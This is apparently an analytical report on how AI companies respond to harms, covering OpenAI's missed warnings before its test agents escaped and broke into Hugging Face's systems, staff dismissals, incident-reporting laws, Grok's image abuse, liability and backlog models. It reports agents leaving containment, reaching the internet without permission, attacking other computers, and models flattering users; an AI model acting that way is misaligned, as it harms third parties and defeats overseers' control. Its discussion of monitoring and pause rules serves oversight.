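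A company could keep most of the benefit of the merger and reduce this risk by having safety researchers work inside the research teams while someone outside research decides whether a model is ready. Reporting lines also don't determine what managers do. About 11 weeks after the merger, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, so the decision is weak evidence of what the merged organisation would do under less scrutiny. Separate safety leadership hadn't guaranteed a good response either, because OpenAI missed several warnings in May and June, before the merger.

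### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No ChatGPT user was harmed, but OpenAI has published far more about how it handled this incident than about how it has handled harm to users. Its published account therefore shows in unusual detail how people inside a company can pass on a warning or fail to do so.

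The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Did not get word to the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the agents' message board | Let the test continue |
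| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents | Repaired the software and resumed testing |
| 11 July | Nothing, as agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, which led them to the break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery of the break-in. According to WIRED, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know on 6 July that the message board existed, although two groups of employees had seen it. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that the working theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now". This caution is reasonable because an odd message among many alerts looks more ominous once the outcome is known. OpenAI itself has been a little stricter. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered"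 an earlier response, while its summary of the report says "should have".

Warnings can easily get lost between teams. If a warning has to pass through three people before it reaches someone who can stop the work, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of arriving. If staff can also send it by a second route of the same length, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises to about 76%, assuming the routes are independent. They wouldn't be if both ended with the same busy executive.

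Some warnings did reach top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the attack because they thought the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so their existence is well established, but it is less clear what the executives knew or discussed elsewhere.

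*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, adds that the two employees said the company introduced no further safeguards in response. Other staff said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made most of the daily security decisions and Altman was not closely involved. Outside researchers who found ways to read employees' messages and users' chat logs said OpenAI at first ignored them too. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws outsiders report. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve faster.

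The emails and the message board call for different remedies. A better reporting system would have helped the team that saw the message board in May, because the right leaders never heard about it. It would not have helped the two employees, whose warning was received but given lower priority than a release date. They needed either a rule that certain concerns stop the work or a person with the authority to stop it and no responsibility for the release date.

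OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for dangerous behaviour by its models in training and testing. Monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff had no sufficient reason to stop it. The company says it is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

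The same default would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because stopping a chatbot cuts off hundreds of millions of people, including some in distress, while stopping an internal test inconveniences a few researchers. OpenAI failed to stop the work in May and June even though doing so would have inconvenienced few people, which makes those missed chances more worrying for social harms. A company could adopt a milder version of the rule for its public products. For example, if reviewers can't explain within a day why conversations about suicide have risen sharply, the company would return to the previous model until they can.

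The researchers who carried out the fullest outside investigation couldn't explain why the early warnings stalled. OpenAI had invited three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine the incident. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that the researchers had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the observation in late May and the week when OpenAI worked out what had happened. OpenAI set these limits on the investigation into its own conduct, though it may have had good reasons to limit such a large task.

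### Should AI companies run like nuclear plants?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He described his colleagues as capable and hard-working, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He pointed to nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He argued that AI companies don't know how to work this way, but that other people do.

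OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's argument conflicts with the case for gradual release, which is that companies need trial and error to find harms they can't predict in a laboratory. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before they switch it on, but nobody at OpenAI could have made a similar list for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people would use as a tutor, a friend or a therapist. Slower planning might not have revealed that some of them would come to believe they had made great discoveries. A company therefore has to learn about unfamiliar social harms partly from public use.

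AI companies could copy a plant's backup safeguards more easily than its slow planning. Most of OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update either didn't test for sycophancy or rewarded it. OpenAI could have added an independent safeguard, such as a sycophancy test that the model had to pass even if users liked it. This would delay each release, but given how long the repair took after the rollback, even a few weeks' delay could have been worthwhile.

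### Fear of speaking up

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

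In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies on such contacts at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says senior leaders knew and supported this. IT staff had failed to remove Wang's access to an executive's account, and Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email through it. Wang reports telling the executive within minutes.

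Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence that OpenAI relied on. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety. But the dismissals could discourage warnings even if they were justified. The letter argues that staff can no longer tell what is allowed. If so, the cautious choice for an employee with a concern is not to raise it or discuss it with an outside expert. The company would then take longer to notice a harm, and there would be no record of why.

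It isn't known whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter since the dismissals. Before then, many were willing to speak, and 394 signed a petition on pacing the development of AI. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm that they can raise concerns. Clear rules would help employees, and OpenAI would face less suspicion about its motives when it enforced them.

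### How much is known about other companies

Journalists have reported on OpenAI far more closely than on its rivals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees, some with the company's approval, and OpenAI has published long accounts of its own failures. A company can look better run than it is if its staff stay silent and it publishes nothing, so the amount of bad news about OpenAI doesn't reliably show how it compares with its rivals.

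The clearest parallel at Anthropic is the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team and left in early 2026 with a public warning about global risks, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Sharma wrote in the letter that it was hard "to truly let our values govern our actions". That suggests pressure similar to OpenAI's, but the letter describes no specific decision, and the warning covered much more than AI. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy three years before OpenAI's flattering update. This is some evidence that it was better prepared, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic's managers act when an employee reports an unexpected harm.

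Memorandum also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over the planned "adult mode". The timing alone doesn't show that the disagreements led to the dismissal. Such details about internal disputes would still help in comparing companies, but they are much scarcer elsewhere.

The delays at Meta and xAI are better documented than their causes. Meta took months to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters, and xAI took 17 days to announce a fuller remedy for Grok's sexualised images. Staff at either company may have warned managers early and been overruled, there may have been too few staff to notice the problem, or managers may have worried about losing users. Each explanation fits the dates, and each would call for a different solution. There is even less evidence here for comparing how managers at Google and Character.AI,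 which makes companion chatbots, weighed safety against growth.

The best direct comparison between companies comes from the tests of AI agents. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other computers, so OpenAI was not the only company that failed to contain its models. According to 杨's summary, OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, including some that experts found the most troubling. Part of that difference may come from how hard each company looks for such incidents and how much it discloses. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research organisation and has long criticised OpenAI, blamed the company's poor security and careless training, but said the others were not much better.

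## Do laws and public reporting make companies respond faster?

From 1 January 2027, developers of advanced AI models will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to New York State. The rule was written for catastrophes, so a company that learns its chatbot is feeding users' delusions will have no such deadline. Other laws address social harms, but they mostly require companies to remove particular images or maintain certain safeguards.

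### What the deadlines cover

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Social harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, since August 2025 | The company becomes aware of a serious incident | Report within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health or rights | Some, if severe |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The company discovers a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost none |
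| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | Report within 72 hours | Almost none |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal rule since May 2026 | A victim sends a platform a valid request | Remove within 48 hours | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Nothing, because the duties are continuous | None for a new harm; yearly reports from July 2027 | Suicide risk and some harms to minors on companion chatbots |

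SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some smaller events also count, such as an injury after a company loses control of a model, but a death like Adam Raine's would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

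The EU code could cover such a death, since it includes serious harm to one person's health. But the company would first have to accept that its model may have played a part, which OpenAI disputes in the Raine case. Signing the code is also voluntary, and while OpenAI signed, Meta refused. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they sign.

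When OpenAI (2026) announced its framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU code, the risks it listed included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not emotional dependence or delusions.

None of the three reporting deadlines covers the time a company takes to notice a harm. New York's may start later than the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo from the governor in which the 72 hours start at the company's "determination" that an incident occurred. Under that reading, a company could spend a month deciding whether something qualified and still report on time.

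The public will see little of what companies report. EU reports go to the authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In California, people can't get the reports through public records requests, and the copies that legislators receive may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. It is also unclear what will happen after a company files a report, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

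New York's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include when the company noticed, contained or fixed the harm. Unless the state asks for those dates, it won't be able to calculate how quickly companies respond.

### Reporting, removing and repairing

None of the five rules sets a deadline for fixing the system, so a company can meet a reporting deadline while its product keeps causing the harm. A removal deadline helps the victim more, but it applies to one image at a time.

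The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule was not yet in force when people used Grok to undress women in pictures in January 2026. It would have helped some victims, but each would have had to find the picture and ask X to remove it. X would then have had 48 hours to do so, and in that time @Grok could have posted another 320,000 images at its peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably wouldn't have applied to the many pictures of women in bikinis.

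SB 243 comes closer to requiring companies to fix a problem. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law turns known remedies into minimum standards, which helps with companies that had ignored them, but it sets no deadline for dealing with a harm nobody had thought of in 2025.

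A repair deadline would be hard to write. OpenAI took more than five months after the GPT-4o rollback to release an update for users in distress, and a 30-day limit might have led to a hasty patch. But a regulator can set a deadline for containing the harm and let the company decide how long the repair takes.

In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done to comply (Popchanovska et al.). OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service about four weeks later. The order made every day of delay costly to OpenAI and protected Italian users in the meantime, but it also deprived them of a service that most were using without trouble.

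### What 9,705 incident reports show

Popchanovska and colleagues made the largest attempt to count how organisations respond when AI fails. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and used a language model to list the responses mentioned in one news article per entry. The model found no responses in 2,803 entries. The researchers then used it to assign each remaining entry up to five of 32 types of response, grouped into eight categories.

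The ranges below show how the results differed among the three databases. An incident can appear in several rows.

| Response | Share of classified incidents |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators act | 33.5–44.6% |
| Someone investigates the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| The organisation restricts or withdraws a system or feature | 19.5–25.2% |
| Someone pays compensation, or a product loses access to a market | 12.6–15.8% |
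| The organisation offers training or support | 10.8–16.5% |
| The organisation denies responsibility or avoids responding | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigations fall under operational processes, a broader category that made up 30% to 35% of all the labels the model assigned. Transparency and accountability, which includes training and support, made up 26% to 30%. Governance and technical changes together made up only about 15%.

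News reports are poor evidence that courts respond to AI failures more often than engineers do, because reporters can read a lawsuit but rarely hear that a company has retrained a model. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their figure for denial and avoidance is probably too low because reporters seldom write about a company that stays silent.

The labels are also imprecise. One entry counted as denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." Two people labelled 300 of the entries and chose the same set of labels for only 27% of them. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's matched each other, so human labelling might not have been more consistent.

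The study can't show how fast companies respond, because the researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before the company had done much. If companies fixed five harms after 3 days and another five after 90, articles written a week after each harm would record only the five quick fixes. The average response time would appear to be 3 days, when the average for all ten is 46.5. Researchers would have to check each incident again months later to find the slow fixes.

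Databases could measure response speed if their editors recorded when a harm began, when the company learned of it and when each measure took effect. Journalists rarely know when the company learned of the harm. The databases also include events with no victim. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), for example, records a company reorganisation on the grounds that it might make future harm more likely. Such entries are useful for following AI policy, but they have no response time to measure.

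### Did regulators change Grok?

Individual cases have better dates. In January 2026, regulators put pressure on X and xAI while the companies were restricting Grok's image tools.

| Date in January 2026 | What governments did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | India gave X 72 hours to report on its response | |
| 9th | | Limited public image requests to subscribers |
| 10th–11th | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | |
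| 12th | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation | |
| 14th | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Announced that @Grok would no longer undress real people |
| 26th | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | |

The order of events is consistent with governments having forced the change but doesn't prove that they did. xAI had begun its own investigation on 28 December. Newspapers were publishing victims' accounts throughout, and AI Forensics' samples suggest that the images were already becoming rarer on the 13th. The investigations by California and the Commission came too late to explain that early decline, though the companies may have expected them.

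The restrictions of 14 January provide better evidence, because one of them applied only where the images were illegal. A company worried only about its reputation or the victims would have had little reason to vary the restriction by country, so the law probably determined where it applied.

Researchers could have estimated how much the law mattered by sending Grok the same requests from different countries before and after the change:

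effect of the law = change where the images are illegal − change where they are legal

If Grok's compliance had fallen from 80% to 20% in the first group of countries and from 80% to 50% in the second, the law would account for about 30 percentage points of the first group's 60-point drop. The other 30 would come from things that affected both groups, such as bad publicity. This assumes that compliance would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. Researchers would also have had to start testing before the restrictions arrived.

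Pressure had less effect on what outsiders couldn't easily see. When Reuters reporters retested the private chatbot on 27–28 January, after all of these actions, it still complied with about two-thirds of their requests. Legal powers also mattered. Canada's privacy commissioner could only recommend a suspension, and the companies refused, though they did promise reports and audits.

### What changed after people sued

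OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. The lawsuit may well have hurried the company, but California's legislature was also considering SB 243, and journalists were reporting on other users in distress. OpenAI had introduced break reminders three weeks before the suit, so those can't have been a response to it. Even if the suit prompted the parental controls, they came more than five months after Raine's death.

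Character.AI faced its first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in October 2024. The company responded by pointing to a new head of trust and safety, a new head of content policy, and more safety engineers, and Popchanovska and colleagues include this response in their data. Recruiting senior staff takes months, so the company had probably hired them before anyone sued. An incident database can still record the hires as a response to the lawsuit because the company announced them afterwards.

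The company made a much larger change in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a proposed national ban on companion chatbots for minors. These pressures probably influenced the decision, since it cut off a popular use of the product. But the change came 13 months after the first suit, and nobody can tell how much each pressure contributed.

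In April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI described looser rules for calling the police. British Columbia didn't sue until September, so its lawsuit can't have caused the change. The attack itself and the Canadian government's anger are likelier causes.

### Should companies owe users a duty of care?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors, and should require them to test for risks and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests. It argues that companies can drop voluntary protections when these become inconvenient, and cites a finding that companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made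 to the White House in 2023.

A duty of care could make companies respond faster because they could be held liable for ignoring a warning. If a safety researcher reported that heavy users were becoming dependent and a manager didn't respond, the unanswered report would be evidence in a future lawsuit. Under such a duty, the researchers who suggested break reminders at OpenAI would have had a stronger argument.

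The group also says under such a law OpenAI would probably have caught the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is plausible, since the testers found them with a few hundred prompts. But OpenAI rejects those findings, so a court would have to decide how good a company's tests must be.

Opponents worry that liability discourages companies from looking for harm, because whatever they find can be used against them. Raine's parents built part of their case on scores from OpenAI's moderation software. If OpenAI had never scored the messages, the parents would have had less evidence that the company could have known about the danger.

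A simple comparison shows when this worry is justified. Let *a* be the chance that a company loses a lawsuit over an injury it never looked for, and *b* the chance that it loses if its records show it knew of the risk. Let *r* be the share of injuries it prevents by looking. Looking reduces the damages it can expect to pay only if:

*b* × (1 − *r*) < *a*

With invented figures of 10% for *a*, 30% for *b* and 50% for *r*, the left side is 15%, so the company would expect to pay more by looking, even though it would prevent half the injuries. If the law treated failure to test as negligence and this raised *a* to 40%, the company would expect to pay much less by looking than by not looking.

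The objection therefore applies mainly to laws that punish companies for harms they knew about, and less to laws that require them to look for harms. Such a requirement could still encourage companies to design tests that find little, which is a reason to have outsiders choose or repeat the tests.

Lawmakers can also make disclosure less risky for companies. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) note that New York's governor wanted companies reporting an incident to be able to distinguish what they controlled from what others did. US aviation rules go further, usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. Lawmakers could show chatbot companies similar leniency for reporting a new harm early, although full immunity would leave injured users without compensation.

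Liability has other drawbacks. A company that fears lawsuits may have its chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide, including those that were helping someone. Small developers may struggle to pay for tests that OpenAI can easily afford.

Compensation also arrives late, and sometimes the company has little money left to pay it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring many of the company's staff. The lawsuits may have contributed to the company's failure, but its technology will probably continue to be used in other products. The group therefore argues for requiring precautions before a launch and relying on the courts only when those fail.

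### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

OpenAI has also set deadlines for itself. In September 2026 it published a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Any employee can report a suspected case. The company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, mostly those involving other organisations, will take longer.

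A broader policy followed on 18 November. OpenAI will now investigate any breach of its safeguards, even if it caused no harm, and disclose it where possible and appropriate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Investigating harmless breaches is valuable because a later breach could cause harm. But the word "appropriate" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over disclosure, and if staff disagree about publishing, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

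The policy came two days after California sued OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped its tests. The suit probably did not prompt it, since OpenAI had published the September framework two months earlier. But state investigators were already asking questions, and the lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

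California's suit against OpenAI gives the company reasons both to disclose incidents and to stay quiet about them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents "over 80 times", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and that it had made only 28 of those incidents public, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The state is using OpenAI's admission against it, which discourages disclosure, but it is also objecting that the public heard so little, which encourages it.

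OpenAI responded to one later escape much faster than it had in the summer. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. Agents had reached the internet in May, about eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. The new monitoring came after that attack but before California's lawsuit, so embarrassment and fear of a repeat may have influenced the company more than the courts did.

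The September deadlines apply to misaligned models, but many social harms don't come from misaligned models. A flattering model might count as misaligned, but a user can also become dependent on a model that behaves exactly as its developers intended. OpenAI reports on harm to users separately, for instance in a community safety report on 30 October. Altman received strange emails in March 2025, and the public learned of them from a newspaper in November. If OpenAI had applied its new deadlines to those emails, the public might have heard about them that spring.

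## Is the response keeping pace with AI progress?

OpenAI caught an escaping AI agent far faster in September 2026 than it had in the summer. A company can speed up that much and still fall behind if new harms emerge faster or each one affects more people.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Keeping pace could mean shorter response times, fewer unresolved harms, or less harm per user. The table covers six months at an imaginary chatbot company. Its user numbers match ChatGPT's in April and October 2025, and the other figures are invented.

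| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to contain a new harm | 30 days | 10 days |
| Harms without a lasting fix | 12 | 18 |
| Weekly users | 500 million | 800 million |
| Share of users who come to harm each week | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Users who come to harm each week | 500,000 | 640,000 |

The company now responds three times as fast, and its product is 20% safer for the average user. But it also has 50% more unresolved harms, and 140,000 more people are harmed each week.

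Response time is the easiest of these measures to improve, because a usage limit or a new system prompt counts as a response. OpenAI began containing GPT-4o's flattery within hours and xAI partly contained Grok's image tool in 12 days, but fixing the underlying problems took months. Harm per user is probably the fairest test of whether a product is getting safer, since it doesn't rise just because the product gains users. Total harm matters more for decisions such as how many crisis counsellors a country needs.

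Outsiders can't calculate any of the three reliably for a real company. OpenAI's prevalence estimates may not be comparable over time, and the big chatbot companies don't publish lists of the harms they have yet to fix.

### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

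A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and its update for users in distress five months later.

The trend in AI time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

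Everyday research is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's work with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data supported and 41 times longer than Google's.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found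 most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

New versions also reach the public quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.3 by March 2026, a new version every two or three months. At that rate, a fix that takes five months spans about two releases.

None of these figures measures how fast new social harms appear. METR tests mostly software tasks, and people can become dependent on a chatbot that can't program for 27 hours. Replika's users fell in love with companions that ran on a 2020 model. GPT-4o became more flattering because OpenAI changed its reward signals, and Grok's surge followed a new button and a post by Musk. Greater ability can reduce some harms, but it makes others worse. GPT-5 challenged delusions more often than GPT-4o had, while Grok's fake images became more convincing after a new model preserved real faces better.

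User numbers, new features and conversation length are probably better guides to social harm than AI progress. ChatGPT gained 300 million weekly users in the six months after April 2025. Even if the share of users with a given problem had stayed the same, the number of people affected would have risen by 60%.

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence of their risks emerges slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected. For example, the researchers in the OpenAI–MIT study surveyed users in November 2024 and published their results in March 2025. A month later, OpenAI released a more flattering model than the one they had studied.

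### How a backlog builds

A formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law after the operations researcher John Little, connects the speed of repair to the number of unresolved harms:

open problems = arrival rate × average time to fix

Suppose four new harms appear each quarter and each takes three quarters to fix. On average, 12 will be open at any time. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted the real ones.

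| New harms per quarter | Quarters to fix each one | Harms open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 24 |

Each time arrivals double, the company has to halve its repair time just to keep the backlog at 12.

The formula describes long-run averages and assumes that the company finishes repairs as fast as new harms arrive. If eight harms arrive each quarter and the team can repair only four, the backlog will grow by four every quarter, from 12 to 28 in a year, rather than settling at 24. Each new harm will wait longer than the last.

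A company's own list would also be too short, because it would leave out harms that nobody there has noticed. If the four harms that arise each quarter each go unnoticed for two quarters, another eight are open with nobody working on them.

There is little reason to think that social harms are multiplying as fast as METR's time horizon. If they were, a company that now takes nine months to fix one would, a year from now, have to do it in about 27 days, and no company could keep speeding up at that rate for long. But even a single doubling of harms would be hard to keep up with when the fix depends on clinical judgment or a long study.

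A company can shrink the backlog by fixing harms sooner or preventing more of them. Other people can also limit the damage from unresolved harms. Much of the disagreement about what to do is over which of these approaches is realistic.

### Does learning from real use still work?

Sam Altman argues for releasing AI gradually because companies learn from real use what goes wrong. His argument has some recent support, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o helped it make later models respond better to people in distress.

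This approach works best when a company learns about a harm before releasing the next version. Complaints about flattery came in time, but OpenAI may replace a model before anyone can finish a six-month study of users' dependence on it.

Release also has to be gradual in practice. OpenAI's flattering update took about two days to reach everyone. Suppose a company instead gave a new version to 1% of its 800 million users for four weeks, and the version harmed 0.07% of them. About 5,600 people would be harmed before the company decided whether to continue, compared with 560,000 after a full release. A four-week trial would help much less with a harm that takes six months to appear, because it would end too early to detect it.

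Altman has become more open to slowing down. At a staff meeting in September 2026, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said companies may need to slow down as AI automates more research and becomes harder to monitor, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026). Both were mainly worried about dangerous capabilities. But the case for gradual release has always depended on people having time to react, and OpenAI's leaders now seem less sure they will.

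### Could companies catch more before release?

Gretchen Krueger, who tested OpenAI's model in 2020, says that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users had been foreseen. If so, the company could have started working on it before people got hurt.

Several other cases fit Krueger's view. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy three years before OpenAI released an update that flattered users. The app DeepNude was making fake nude images from photographs of women in 2019, so xAI had ample warning that people would try this with Grok. Nine Reuters reporters needed only 55 requests to show that Grok's safeguards were weak, and xAI's staff could have made the same requests before adding a button that let users edit other people's pictures.

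However, people tend to remember the warnings that came true, and a manager who receives 20 warnings can't know in advance which two will matter.

Testing all 20 warnings may still be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong, provided that the tests can detect the harm. If each test takes one person two weeks, the company can find two real harms in 40 person-weeks. A single repair that takes ten people five months would use about 220 person-weeks.

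AI companies can't keep pace with some harms. Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model praises bad ideas or makes fake nude images of strangers, but even with the slow planning that David Robinson recommends, they can't find out before release how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely person.

### Defences outside the companies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on fixing models. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because people and organisations had to adapt to them. They expect AI to change society gradually for the same reason, which would give institutions time to respond.

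They also argue that a model often can't determine from the text of a request whether it is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or part of a fraud. An email filter or a bank has more context, and its protection works no matter which model wrote the message. That is a big advantage with open models, because no company can recall them.

For social harms, the equivalents of an email filter include doctors, schools, crisis lines and the websites where people post images. Jim, the sign-maker who believed that Grok was alive, went to several hospitals while his family did not know that a chatbot was involved. With almost no extra effort, doctors could routinely ask patients with sudden delusions about chatbots. They might then catch such cases whether the patient used Grok, ChatGPT or a companion site with no safeguards team.

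Outside defences are much weaker when nobody else knows about the harm. Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and her family but told ChatGPT, so only OpenAI was in a position to notice.

Slow adoption also offers less protection in private conversations with chatbots than it does at work. A hospital may take years to decide whether to let AI read its scans, but a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot right away, without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to electricity is therefore more convincing for jobs and industries than for private conversations.

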